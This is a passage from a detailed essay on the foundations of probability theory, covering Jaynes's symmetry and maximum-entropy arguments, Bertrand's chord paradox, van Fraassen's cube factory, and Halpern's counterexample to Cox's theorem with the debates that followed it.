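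- It represents equivalent states of knowledge by equal plausibilities. If two problems differ only in how someone has labelled the propositions, the robot gives the same answers in both.

The conditions about real numbers, common sense and agreement between methods are roughly what Cox had assumed, and they lead to the product and sum rules. Jaynes called the other two "interface" conditions because they concern how the robot turns outside information into numbers. Most of what follows depends on the one about equivalent states of knowledge, which we can call the equivalence requirement. Jaynes had used it before the book, in *Prior Probabilities* (1968).

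Jaynes called the resulting probabilities subjective because they describe a state of knowledge, but also objective, in much the same sense as Keynes's, because they do not depend on who is reasoning. Ramsey allowed two people with the same information to disagree, but for Jaynes at least one of them must be violating a requirement.

Jaynes claimed that probability theory supplies "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference", a phrase Van Horn quotes in an online post, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*. The claim still has defenders. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, uses it to argue that learning from experience requires only consistency between beliefs and evidence, not an assumption that nature is uniform.

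Jaynes left open whether probability theory is itself free of contradictions. Ruling out its rivals does not prove that it is. The rules are consistent at least for finitely many propositions, because counting truth assignments produces numbers that obey all of them. Whether the starting values are unique is a separate question, and the answer depends on how broadly the equivalence requirement applies.

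### Relabelling and the probability 1/N

Suppose the premise X implies that exactly one of the propositions A₁, A₂, …, A_N is true. The sum rule makes their probabilities add up to 1 but does not determine them individually. Jaynes found them by comparing two problems. Problem I is to find the probabilities of A₁ to A_N given X. Problem II is the same except that the first two labels are swapped, so that A₁′ is A₂ and A₂′ is A₁.

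A₁ and A₂′ are the same proposition under two names, and the premise has not changed. Therefore

P(A₁ | X) in problem I = P(A₂′ | X) in problem II.

This holds for every premise, including one that strongly favours A₁. Now suppose that X treats A₁ and A₂ alike, so that whatever it implies about one it also implies about the other. Then the robot knows exactly as much about the proposition labelled 2 in problem II as about the proposition labelled 2 in problem I. The equivalence requirement gives

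P(A₂′ | X) in problem II = P(A₂ | X) in problem I.

Together the two equations give P(A₁ | X) = P(A₂ | X). If X contains the same information about all N propositions, the argument works for every pair, so all N probabilities are equal. Since they add up to 1, each is 1/N. By the sum rule, a proposition that is true in exactly M of the N cases has probability M/N. This is Laplace's definition of probability, derived here as a theorem. In Jaynes's example, an urn holds ten numbered balls, of which numbers 4, 6 and 7 are black, so the probability of drawing a black ball is 3/10.

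The symmetry argument rules out some assignments that Cox's rules allow. The reasoner who gave Laplace's three urns the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 broke none of them. But swapping the labels on urns 1 and 2 leaves the premise "exactly one of the three urns is black" unchanged, while the probability for the urn labelled 1 changes from 1/2 to 1/4. The reasoner has therefore assigned two different probabilities to the same proposition on the same information. The reasoner could defend the assignment by citing a hunch about a particular urn. Jaynes can accept the hunch, but it must then be included in the premise, which is no longer symmetric.

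When the premise is a formula of propositional logic, we can test mechanically whether it is symmetric between two propositions by exchanging them throughout the formula and checking whether the result is equivalent to the original. For example, if the premise is that Keynes's book has exactly one of the colours red, black and blue, exchanging "red" and "black" gives an equivalent premise, so those two are equally probable. Exchanging "red" and "not red" gives "exactly one of not-red, black and blue is true", which is not equivalent to the original, so symmetry does not justify the step from "red or not red" to a probability of 1/2.

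Exchanging symbols does not always determine the probabilities. Suppose the premise is only that the book has *at most* one of the three colours. Exchanging colours shows that red, black and blue are equally probable, but no exchange turns any of them into "none of these". We could give each colour a probability of 0.3 and "none" 0.1, or each colour 0.1 and "none" 0.7, and exchanging colours would leave either assignment unchanged. Counting truth assignments gives each of the four cases a probability of 1/4, but this requires a stronger principle than the exchange of symbols.

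### Bertrand's chord

A continuous quantity has infinitely many possible values, so we can't list them and permute the labels. The standard example of the trouble this causes is Bertrand's chord problem, published in 1889. Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

If the radius is R, each side of the triangle is at a distance R/2 from the centre. A chord is therefore longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than R/2 from the centre. There are three well-known answers:

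- **1/2**, if the distance from the centre to the chord is equally likely to be anything from 0 to R, since half of those distances are below R/2.
- **1/3**, if the ends of the chord are equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference. Put one corner of the triangle at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end is on the far arc.
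- **1/4**, if the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, since a circle of radius R/2 has a quarter of the area.

Bertrand concluded that the question was ill posed. Jaynes (1973) quoted ten authors on the subject in *The Well-Posed Problem*, and only one, Émile Borel, was willing to favor an answer. Borel chose 1/2 but gave no proof. Most writers took the puzzle as a reason to abandon the principle of indifference.

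Jaynes restated the problem as one about tossing long straws onto a floor marked with a circle. If a straw crosses the circle, what is the probability that the chord it makes is longer than the side of the triangle? The statement does not specify which way the observer is facing, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies. If the problem still has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these things, so each omission gives a symmetry. The reasoning then has the same two steps as the relabelling argument. One equation relates two descriptions of the same straws, and another expresses that two observers have the same information.

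The first symmetry is rotation. Observers facing different directions have the same problem, so the probability of finding the chord's midpoint in a given place can depend only on that place's distance from the centre. All three answers satisfy this condition.

The argument from scale is easiest to follow with a function G. Let G(u) be the probability that the midpoint lies within a fraction u of the radius from the centre, so that the answer to Bertrand's question is G(1/2). Draw a smaller circle with the same centre, whose radius is a fraction v of the larger radius. A straw that crosses both circles makes a chord in each, and the two chords have the same midpoint. It crosses the smaller circle exactly when that midpoint lies inside it. So, among straws that cross the smaller circle, the probability that the midpoint lies within uv of the larger radius is G(uv)/G(v). But that distance is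 a fraction u of the *smaller* radius, and an observer who sees only the smaller circle has the original problem and assigns it G(u). Hence

G(uv) = G(u) × G(v).

The solutions are G(u) = u^q for positive q, and the answer to Bertrand's question is (1/2)^q. Uniform distances correspond to q = 1 and uniform areas to q = 2. Uniform endpoints give G(u) = (2/π) × arcsin(u), which is not a power of u, so they are ruled out, along with their answer of 1/3. Straws with uniform endpoints on one circle would give 1/3 there but about 0.48 on a concentric circle half as wide.

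Moving the circle settles the value of q. We can describe a straw by its distance r from the centre and the direction θ of the perpendicular from the centre to the straw. If the circle moves a distance b, the direction stays the same and the distance changes by b × cos θ. This change is the same for all straws with the same direction, so a narrow interval of distances from the old centre becomes an interval of equal width from the new one. Observers at the two centres have the same information, so they must assign the same density at r as at the shifted distance. Since b can vary, the density can't depend on r. That means q = 1, and the answer is 1/2.

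Poincaré had already worked out which distribution of lines stays the same when the plane is rotated or shifted. Jaynes thought this had convinced few people because Bertrand's problem does not state that the lines have this property, so assuming it looks like another guess about what "random" means. Jaynes instead derived the property from the fact that the problem does not specify a position or orientation. He described this as applying indifference to problems instead of events, and argued that all the successful uses of the old principle fit this description. For example, a question about poker hands does not specify the order of the pack before the shuffle. If the question has an answer, it must be the same for all 52! orders, and this yields the usual probabilities.

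He also expected real straws to behave as calculated. Any other distribution would give different results on slightly different circles, and a person who can't be sure of hitting a circle at all is unlikely to have the skill to arrange that. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The lengths of the 128 chords closely matched the predicted distribution. In a sample of that size, the share of long chords typically varies by about four percentage points, so the experiment can distinguish 1/2 from 1/3 for straws tossed this way.

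### Straws and spinners

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel distinguishes two ways of trying to resolve the paradox. One is to separate several problems that Bertrand's wording does not distinguish, and the other is to argue that the wording already poses a single definite problem. Jaynes took the second approach. Shackel objects that Jaynes solved a different problem from Bertrand's by replacing a general question about chords with a special one about straws.

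We can test this by changing the procedure. Suppose we draw a random chord by fixing a spinner at the centre of the circle, spinning it twice, and joining the two points on the circumference where it stops. The probability of a long chord is then 1/3. It remains 1/3 if we rotate the apparatus, build it at half the size or move it across the room, so the spinner has all three symmetries in an ordinary sense.

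The spinner fails to satisfy Jaynes's equations only if the chords drawn for one circle must also serve as random chords of another. This requirement makes sense for straws, because a straw lies across the floor whether or not there is a circle under it, and it can cross several circles at once. A spinner produces chords only for its own circle. Jaynes's derivation therefore requires lines that exist independently of the circle, which Bertrand's wording does not provide. Jaynes introduced them when he restated the problem with straws, remarking that the restatement presumably did "no violence to the problem".

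R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) quotes Alon Drory's conclusion that rotation, scaling and translation can yield each of the three classical answers, and others. The spinner shows how the same transformations can yield 1/3.

Shackel's objection succeeds against the claim that Bertrand's question has the answer 1/2 as it stands, but it does not damage the derivation for someone whose premise includes the straws. Jaynes's fallback was that, as a matter of courtesy, we should presume that a problem has a definite solution until someone proves otherwise. This is sensible advice for exam questions but much weaker as a principle of logic, because a request for a number is no evidence that the premise determines one.

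### The cube factory

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre? If we spread the probability evenly over lengths, the answer is 1/2. But the same cubes have volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a side of at most 1 centimetre has a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre, so spreading the probability evenly over volumes gives 1/8. Spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4.

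The result of applying scale invariance here depends on what we mean by it. If we mean only that the answer should be the same in inches as in centimetres, all three answers meet the requirement, because we convert the maximum along with everything else.

The chord argument used a stronger requirement. To apply it to the cubes, suppose an inspector throws away every cube above a certain size, and require that the problem for the remaining cubes be the same as before except for the smaller maximum. If G(u) is now the probability that the side is at most a fraction u of the maximum, we again get G(uv) = G(u) × G(v), and so G(u) = u^q. Uniform distributions over length, area and volume correspond to q = 1, 2 and 3. This version of scale invariance therefore permits the conflicting answers, along with infinitely many others. With the straws, moving the circle fixed the value of q. There is no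 comparable way to fix q for the cubes, because adding a fixed amount to every side would give the factory a smallest size where it had none before.

If the premise contains no length at all, not even a maximum, then multiplying every length by the same factor leaves the problem unchanged. The range from 1 to 2 centimetres must therefore be as probable as the range from 1/2 to 1, or from 1/4 to 1/2. The density is proportional to 1/length, which Jeffreys had already recommended for quantities of unknown scale. Using length, area or volume now gives the same probabilities, because doubling the side always multiplies the volume by eight. But there are infinitely many such ranges below 2 centimetres, and if they all have the same positive probability, the total is infinite.

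Setting a minimum size would solve this. If no side is shorter than 0.01 centimetres, the probability of a side of at most 1 centimetre is log 100 / log 200, or about 0.87, whether we calculate with lengths or with volumes. With a minimum of a millionth of a centimetre, it is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the minimum shrinks towards zero. Van Fraassen's problem has no minimum above zero, so it has no answer of this kind.

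Jaynes admitted in 1973 that his method does not solve every problem, and gave an example similar to the cube problem. Suppose a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If the proportion of wine is uniform, the answer is 1/2, but if the ratio of water to wine is uniform, it is 1/3. Jaynes suggested that such a problem has too many symmetries instead of too few, so no distribution can satisfy them all. This is true of the cube problem if we require the same answer whether the side or any power of it is uniform. The probability of a side below half the maximum would then have to equal the probability of a side below a quarter of it, an eighth of it, and so on, which leaves no probability for any of the sizes in between.

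Jaynes's policy of starting every calculation from a finite set of propositions does not help either, because one still has to choose between equal steps of length and equal steps of volume. The premise has to include more information, such as how the machine sets the size of a cube. If a worker turns a dial that controls the length of the side, that is a reason to prefer 1/2, much as the use of thrown straws was a reason to prefer 1/2 for the chord.

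### Averages and maximum entropy

Often a premise neither treats the possibilities alike nor gives their probabilities. It might give an average instead. Suppose a die has three faces, with 1, 2 and 3 spots, and the premise is that the expected number of spots is 2.5. The faces can't all have probability 1/3, because then the expected number would be 2. But many distributions fit. The probabilities could be 0, 1/2 and 1/2, or 1/4, 0 and 3/4, or any weighted average of those two distributions.

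Jaynes proposed in 1957 that we should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, where the entropy of the probabilities p₁, …, p_n is

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_n log p_n).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally probable. According to Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, the reason to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the evidence is that it is "maximally non-committal" about whatever the evidence leaves undetermined. Assigning the die probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, for instance, would rule out a one for no reason.

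Suppose the premise fixes the expected value of a quantity that equals f_i in case i. At the maximum, no small transfer of probability between cases that preserves both the total and the expected value can increase the entropy. This requires log p_i to be a constant minus λ × f_i, so

p_i = e^(−λf_i) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the given average determines λ. For the three-sided die with an average of 2.5, the probabilities come to about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. Without an average in the premise, λ is zero and the formula gives 1/n, in agreement with the relabelling argument.

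Entropy is also linked to counting. The number of sequences of N tosses that contain n₁ ones, n₂ twos and n₃ threes is N!/(n₁! × n₂! × n₃!). For long sequences, the logarithm of this number divided by N is very nearly the entropy of the frequencies. So the great majority of long sequences that average 2.5 have frequencies close to 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62.

When f is the energy of a physical system, the formula is the Boltzmann distribution and λ is inversely proportional to the temperature. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, points out that physicists know energy is the relevant quantity for a system in thermal equilibrium, but never know the expected energy. They leave λ open and find its value with a thermometer.

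### Friedman and Shimony's objection

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy conflicts with the rules of probability. Their example was a physical system with several energy states, but Caticha makes the point more simply with a three-sided die.

A robot that knows nothing about the three-sided die gives each face a probability of 1/3. Suppose it then learns that the average number of spots is m, and maximises entropy. The probability of a two stays at 1/3 if m is 2 and falls for every other value of m, for example to 0.27 if m is 1.5 or 2.5. By the sum and product rules, the robot's initial probability for a two must be the average of the probabilities it would have after learning m, weighted by the initial probabilities of the different values of m. None of those later probabilities exceeds 1/3, so their average can be 1/3 only if the robot was certain from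 the start that m is 2, even though it was supposed to know nothing about the die.

Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, proved that the same thing happens with any quantity that takes at least three different values. For each possible value E, the initial probability 1/n must be a weighted average over λ of the terms e^(−λE)/Z. Each term curves upwards as a function of E, except the one with λ = 0, which is flat. If any weight is on the curved terms, the average also curves upwards, so it can't equal 1/n at three different values of E. All the weight must therefore be on λ = 0, the uniform distribution.

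Shimony also explained why the robot should not be certain that the long-run average is 3.5. A die favours some faces if its centre of mass is off centre. To be certain of the average, the robot would have to give zero probability to nearly every position of the centre of mass, although it has no information about how the die is weighted.

Jaynes's defenders replied quickly. Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, thought the result showed that maximum entropy was consistent with Bayes' rule. In their view, "the expected value is the one that equal probabilities would give" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" mean the same thing. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that they mean the same thing only to someone who already accepts maximum entropy. He added that estimating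 an average in advance is different from being certain of it. This seems right. Before an unknown three-sided die is tossed, the best estimate of its average is 2, but a true average of 2.2 would not be very surprising.

Caticha's reply uses symmetry. Someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to single out the average number of *spots*. If we renumber the faces so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1, the same reasoning makes a different face improbable. Caticha therefore sees the mistake as introducing the unknown average at all. A robot that maximises entropy for each possible average m and then averages the results is using the information that the die is biased against twos by an unknown amount.

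The symmetry breaks where Caticha says it does. But a real die has a long-run average whether or not we single it out, and the robot can use the rules of probability to work out what it would believe if it learned that average. Suppose it starts by treating every possible set of long-run frequencies for the three faces as equally probable, which favours no face. If it then learns that the average is 2, the frequencies of one and three must be equal, and each can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The frequency of two can then be anything from 0 to 1, and the robot's probability for a two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If it learns instead that the average is 2.5, the probability falls to 1/4. When the robot's probabilities for a two are weighted by how probable each long-run average is, their mean is exactly 1/3, as the rules of probability require.

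So if a robot learns as a fact about the die that the average is 2, Bayes' rule gives 1/2 and maximum entropy gives 1/3. The best defence of maximum entropy is that it does something other than update on a fact about the die. In Jaynes's formula, "the expected value is 2.5" is a condition on the robot's own probabilities, not a statement about the die that the robot could be uncertain about beforehand, so Friedman and Shimony have nothing to average over.

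The drawback is that measurements no longer fit the formula automatically, since people measure the average of a sample. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, found Jaynes's argument for replacing expected values with observed averages unsatisfactory, and held that the dispute over Bayes' rule depends largely on this step. Caticha, although a defender of maximum entropy, agrees that the substitution is safe only for large samples, and only when we know that the average is relevant. For example, if the three-sided die comes up three on a single toss, the sample average is 3. The only distribution with an expected value of 3 gives that face a probability of 1, so the robot becomes certain that the die will always come up three.

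## Halpern's counterexample and the gap in the proof, 1990 to 1999

Jaynes relied on Cox's theorem for the product and sum rules and used symmetry only to find starting values. During the 1990s several logicians and computer scientists re-examined the theorem's proof and found that the functions F and S need not lead to probability if only a few plausibility values occur. The best-known result is a counterexample by Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University. He presented it at a conference in 1996 and published the full version, *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, in 1999.

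### A scale with three values

It was already known that F and S are not enough by themselves. In *Measure-Free Conditioning, Probability and Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (1989), Dubois and Prade had connected Cox's framework with other theories of uncertainty, including possibility theory. In 1990 they described plausibilities on a finite set of cases for which S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = min(x, y). No rescaling turns this F into multiplication.

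The simplest scale of this kind has three values. A proposition gets 1 if it follows from the premise, 0 if the premise refutes it, and 1/2 otherwise. Negation exchanges 0 and 1 and leaves 1/2 unchanged, so S(x) = 1 − x. If B is undecided given X, and A is undecided given B and X, then "A and B" is undecided given X, so F(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2. For every other pair of values, F also gives the smaller of the two.

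Exactly one of Laplace's three urns is black. "Urn 1 or urn 2 is black" has plausibility 1/2, which here means "undecided". "Urn 1 is black" also has plausibility 1/2, both on the original premise and given that urn 1 or urn 2 is black. The product rule could hold only if a rescaling replaced 1/2 by 0 or 1, which would turn "undecided" into "impossible" or "certain".

This scale is just deductive logic with a label for "don't know", yet it satisfies both of Cox's assumptions. The requirement that F be strictly increasing excludes it, as it excludes min in general. Halpern says that Cox's smoothness condition also excludes the example, since min is not differentiable where x = y. This is doubtful, because the three-valued scale fixes F at only six pairs of inputs, and a smooth function can match min at all six while differing from it elsewhere.

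### From some triples to all triples

The same freedom affects the associativity equation. Cox's regrouping of "A and B and C" proves it only for triples of numbers that occur as the plausibilities C | X, B | C ∧ X and A | B ∧ C ∧ X. But Cox solved the equation by differentiating it, which requires it to hold throughout a range of values.

With three urns, the regrouping argument imposes no restriction. In the chain from X to C to B to A, each step that is not certain eliminates at least one case, so only one case is left after two such steps. Every triple therefore contains a 0 or a 1, which makes the equation trivial. With four urns, one of them black, counting cases gives a single triple without a 0 or a 1, namely 3/4, 2/3, 1/2. More cases produce more triples, but any finite set of cases produces only finitely many.

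According to Halpern, the mathematician Jeff Paris was the first to notice a problem. In *The Uncertain Reasoner's Companion* (1994), Paris remarked that when one tries to fill in the details of Cox's proof, "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost". He then gave a rigorous proof from these assumptions, in addition to the existence of F and S:

- Plausibilities lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for impossible propositions and 1 for certain ones.
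- S is decreasing.
- F is continuous, and strictly increasing when both inputs are positive.
- For any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error, however small, there are propositions X, C, B and A for which C | X, B | C ∧ X and A | B ∧ C ∧ X are within that margin of the three numbers.

The last of these, the density assumption, closes the gap because F is continuous. If the two sides of the associativity equation agree at triples arbitrarily close to a given triple, they must agree at that triple too. The plausibility values could be just the rational numbers, but there must be infinitely many of them, so no finite set of cases can satisfy the assumption. Paris himself did not find it very appealing.

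### Twelve cases

Paris's proof left open whether the density assumption was necessary. Halpern showed that without it the conclusion can fail, even when F and S are very well behaved.

Halpern's example has twelve possible cases, exactly one of which is true. Each case has a weight, and the plausibility of a query is normally its share of the total weight of the cases that the premise allows, as in ordinary probability. The cases form four groups of three, with relative weights 3, 2, 6; 5, 6, 8; 3, 8, 8; and 3, 2, 14. Halpern multiplies the weights in the second group by 10⁴, in the third by 10⁸ and in the fourth by 10¹⁸, so that the groups hardly affect one another.

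The example departs from probability in one way. Whenever the premise allows all three cases of the fourth group, their relative weights are 3 − δ, 2 + δ and 14, where δ is a very small positive number. If the premise excludes any of the three, the original weights apply. Someone who reasons this way compares the first two cases in the ratio 3 − δ to 2 + δ, but switches to 3 to 2 on learning that the third is false.

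The plausibilities that matter are these:

| Group | Relative weights | First or second case, given the group | First case, given the first or second | First case, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In every row, F must produce the last number from the two before it. Group 1, for example, requires F(5/11, 3/5) = 3/11. Multiplication gives the right result for the first three groups but not for the fourth, where it gives 3/19.

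Now test the associativity equation with x = 11/19, y = 5/11 and z = 3/5. By group 2, F(x, y) is 5/19, and so by group 4

F(F(x, y), z) = F(5/19, 3/5) = (3 − δ)/19.

By group 1, F(y, z) is 3/11, and so by group 3

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(11/19, 3/11) = 3/19.

The results differ, so no function that fits the table is associative. (Halpern writes the two inputs of F in the opposite order, which does not affect the argument.) Cox's derivation does not apply because the twelve cases contain no chain of propositions with the plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in succession. Each pair of neighbouring values occurs, but in different groups.

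Nor can any rescaling w turn these plausibilities into probabilities. If w produced the product rule, we would have

w(3/19) = w(11/19) × w(3/11), from group 3,

= w(11/19) × w(5/11) × w(3/5), from group 1,

= w(5/19) × w(3/5), from group 2,

= w((3 − δ)/19), from group 4.

So w would give two different plausibilities the same value, which a rescaling cannot do. Halpern's result rules out every one-to-one w, even one that does not preserve the order of the plausibilities.

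Most of Halpern's work goes into showing that a suitable F exists. If the inputs 5/19 and 3/5 also occurred somewhere with the output 3/19, F would need two values for the same inputs. The value 5/19 does occur in group 2, but only for a single case, which can't be split further. The large multipliers prevent coincidences elsewhere. When a premise covers several groups, the plausibilities are within 0.002 of their values for the heaviest group alone. Halpern checks the remaining combinations in an appendix and makes δ too small to reverse any comparison between unequal plausibilities. He then extends F from the finitely many pairs that occur to all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. The extended function is infinitely differentiable, symmetric in its inputs, and strictly increasing for positive inputs.

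The negation function is 1 − x, because the shift moves weight from one case to another without changing the total. For any fixed premise, these plausibilities are ordinary probabilities, and they break the rules of probability only when the premise changes.

Since δ can be as small as one likes, no experiment could distinguish this reasoner from one who follows the product rule exactly, so the example is not a serious alternative to probability. Halpern himself asked what his result implied about the use of probability and answered, "Not much." He conjectured that any plausibilities that satisfy Cox's assumptions are at least close to some that can be rescaled into probabilities, although he was unsure how to define "close".

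### Other proofs with the same gap

The example affects several other theorems. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had derived the product rule from the stronger assumption that the plausibilities of mutually exclusive propositions add up. This gives the equation

F(x, y + z) = F(x, y) + F(x, z).

If the equation holds for all numbers with y + z no greater than 1, and F is smooth, then F must be proportional to its second input. Since F(x, 1) = x, it follows that F(x, y) = xy. But Halpern's plausibilities are also additive, and they don't obey the product rule. In the fourth group, the equation requires F(5/19, 3/5) and F(5/19, 2/5) to sum to 5/19. Their actual values, (3 − δ)/19 and (2 + δ)/19, do so for every δ. Reichenbach needed the equation to hold at values that never occur among the twelve cases.

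The counterexample does not apply to Aczél's theorem about probability, which is separate from his solution of the associativity equation, because he assumed that plausibilities take every value in some interval. Halpern doubted that this assumption was enough to complete the proof. Aczél told him that he knew of the problem. In 1975, Aczél had published similar results with an assumption stronger than density. Three versions of Cox's theorem from the artificial intelligence literature of the 1980s made no comparable assumption, and the counterexample refutes all three.

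Halpern's counterexample also refutes part of a theorem in Terrence Fine's *Theories of Probability* (1973). Fine started with non-numerical judgements that one proposition, given its premise, is at least as probable as another, given its own. He claimed that if these judgements meet certain conditions, there are numbers that agree with them and an associative F that combines the numbers. Halpern's argument depends only on which plausibilities are equal. Their order determines that, so any other numbers with the same order would fail in the same way.

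### Snow's reply

Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, answered the conference version of Halpern's paper. Halpern had written that Cox saw no need to check that the associativity equation holds for all numbers. Snow pointed out that Cox had assumed this in 1946, when he required F to satisfy the equation for arbitrary values of x, y and z immediately after deriving it. No F for the twelve cases can do that, so Halpern's example does not meet Cox's conditions.

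Snow repeated the point on a mailing list in March 1999, after the journal version had appeared. In May Halpern replied that he was "embarrassed to admit" that Snow was right, but he thought the correction affected neither his mathematics nor its interpretation. He also noted that Cox had left the assumption out of a later paper, from 1978. Snow answered that by then Cox no longer needed it, because he had come to treat the rules of probability as relationships among variables and had explicitly stated which values the variables could take.

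Snow also complained that Cox's followers had turned his theorem into a law obliging everyone to use a single probability distribution. He wrote that learning about Cox from them was "like studying Aristotle by reading Ayn Rand". Van Horn, who was also on the list, responded that arguments have to be judged on their own merits, whatever Cox believed. Halpern agreed, and added that anyone who relies on such an argument should state its assumptions exactly, which few people had done.

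Snow was right that Cox had stated the assumption, but Halpern thought it made the theorem *less* convincing. He explained in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999) that any associative function that is smooth enough becomes multiplication after rescaling. This is a fact about functions, whatever they represent, so someone who simply assumes that F is associative everywhere has already assumed most of the product rule.

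The negation function raises the same difficulty. Cox's argument establishes the equation x × S(S(y)/x) = y × S(S(x)/y) only for plausibilities that occur, but he assumed it for all values. Associativity is at least a familiar property, but it is hard to see why anyone would find this equation obvious in advance. Halpern knew of nobody except Paris who had mentioned the need for it, and noted that Snow had not discussed it either. Cox's 1978 paper avoids the equation by assuming S(x) = 1 − x from the start, but this assumes more of the conclusion.

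### Ways to restore the theorem

*Cox's Theorem Revisited* gives several sets of assumptions from which the theorem does follow. One of them keeps Paris's conditions on S and F and replaces density with the requirement that the equations for F and S hold for all numbers from 0 to 1. This version applies to finite sets of cases and is the closest to what Cox did in 1946. Its weakness is that it restricts the values of F and S at numbers that are not the plausibility of anything. Someone who cares only about Halpern's twelve cases has no obvious reason to accept that restriction.

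Another version enlarges the set of cases by letting the reasoner also consider an endless series of fair coin tosses unrelated to the original question. This adds infinitely many propositions, such as "at least three of the first eight tosses are heads", and it is reasonable to suppose that their plausibilities leave no gaps. If the enlarged system satisfies all of Paris's assumptions, it can be rescaled into probability, and so can the original part of it. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage had used a similar device in 1954 in his theory of preferences. Halpern objected that adding such events forces people to have opinions about things they never wanted to consider. The reasoner with the twelve cases could not add the coins and keep the same F. Some propositions about the tosses would have plausibilities extremely close to 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in succession, and continuity would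 then require (3 − δ)/19 to equal 3/19.

The remaining version, which seems to me the most natural, keeps each set of cases finite but uses the same F and S for all of them. The values that fill the range can then come from different problems. Halpern thought this fitted the outlook of both Cox and Jaynes. Jaynes wanted every calculation to begin with a finite set of propositions, but he plainly did not want new rules for each set.

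Under this requirement, a single extra problem is enough to expose the inconsistency in Halpern's F, without any infinite set. Suppose someone who uses F also applies it to an urn of 19 balls, of which 3 are red, 2 black, 6 blue and 8 white. The plausibility that a drawn ball is not white is 11/19. Given that it is not white, the plausibility that it is red or black is 5/11, and given that it is red or black, the plausibility that it is red is 3/5. The twelve cases lack this chain. Depending on how the three values are grouped when F combines them, the plausibility of drawing a red ball is either (3 − δ)/19 or 3/19.

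I therefore think the example exposes an assumption but does not refute Cox. It does refute a theorem about a single, isolated set of cases, which is how many people had understood Cox's result. But the aim was to find general rules of reasoning, and a conjunction function that fails on another urn is not a general rule. Requiring one F for all problems also justifies associativity better than its mathematical familiarity does, because the restriction then applies to plausibilities that do occur, even if only in other problems.

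### Finite problems and finite scales

Van Horn defended the density assumption, which he called universality, along the same lines. He argued that mathematics would have made little progress if every new subject had needed its own rules of logic. He also denied that a finite set of propositions can have only finitely many plausibilities. In Halpern's framework, the premise is always a set of the listed cases, so a finite list allows only finitely many premises. Van Horn's premises may contain any relevant information, even if the listed propositions do not express it.

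One of Van Horn's examples uses the single proposition that a certain point lies on the vertical side of a right-angled triangle. The premise gives the triangle's width and height and says that the point lies somewhere on the perimeter. As the triangle gets taller, the plausibility of the proposition should rise smoothly. Van Horn has it rising almost to certainty, but if the point is equally likely to be anywhere on the perimeter, it can only approach 1/2, because the sloping side of a tall, thin triangle is about as long as the vertical one. The values above 1/2 come from the proposition's negation, that the point is not on the vertical side. Snow had similarly argued that people often base a plausibility on a measurement. The plausibility that an atom will decay within an hour depends on its measured half-life, which could have almost any value.

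Halpern's remaining objection was that all these versions exclude a scale with only finitely many degrees of belief. A doctor, for instance, might distinguish only seven degrees of confidence in a diagnosis. Van Horn complained that Halpern never explained why anyone would want such a scale. A stronger reply is that a strictly increasing F already excludes it when there are enough independent events. If v is the plausibility of heads on one toss, the plausibility of two heads is F(v, v), which is less than F(v, 1) = v. Each further head lowers the plausibility again, but a seven-point scale eventually has to give the same value to a run of heads and a longer run, as the three-valued scale does at once. Anyone who prefers such a scale therefore has to reject strictness, whether or not they accept the density assumption.

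For people who accept strictness but are interested in only one finite set of cases, the theorem still needs another condition. The computer scientist Nir Friedman suggested to Halpern that it might be enough to require that no two plausibilities are equal except where logic makes them certain or impossible. Halpern's construction violates this condition because it uses values such as 5/11 in more than one group. However, the condition also rules out a fair die, because its six faces are equally plausible.

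## Theorems with other assumptions, 2000 to 2017

A condition that rules out a fair die is a poor foundation for probability. Between 2000 and 2017, mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists proposed at least seven other sets of assumptions. Some make the associativity equation hold for enough triples of values, while others allow proofs that don't use it.

### Reusing a value

The Swedish computer scientists Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin replied to Halpern at two conferences in 2000. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) presents a later form of their theory, most of which they had written by 2003. Besides F and S, they assume a function G, which gives the plausibility of "A or B" from the plausibilities of A and B when A and B are mutually exclusive. They require both F and G to be strictly increasing.

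Refinability replaces the assumption of density. If the value p occurs anywhere in a problem, then for any possible proposition A we can introduce a new subcase B whose plausibility given A is p. Two new subcases may be independent, so that learning one leaves the plausibility of the other unchanged, or mutually exclusive if their values leave room for both. Plausibilities that do not involve the new subcases do not change. The justification is that whatever process produced the value p could produce it again in another part of the problem. For example, if a draw from an urn of eleven balls gave the value 5/11, a similar draw could follow any other event.

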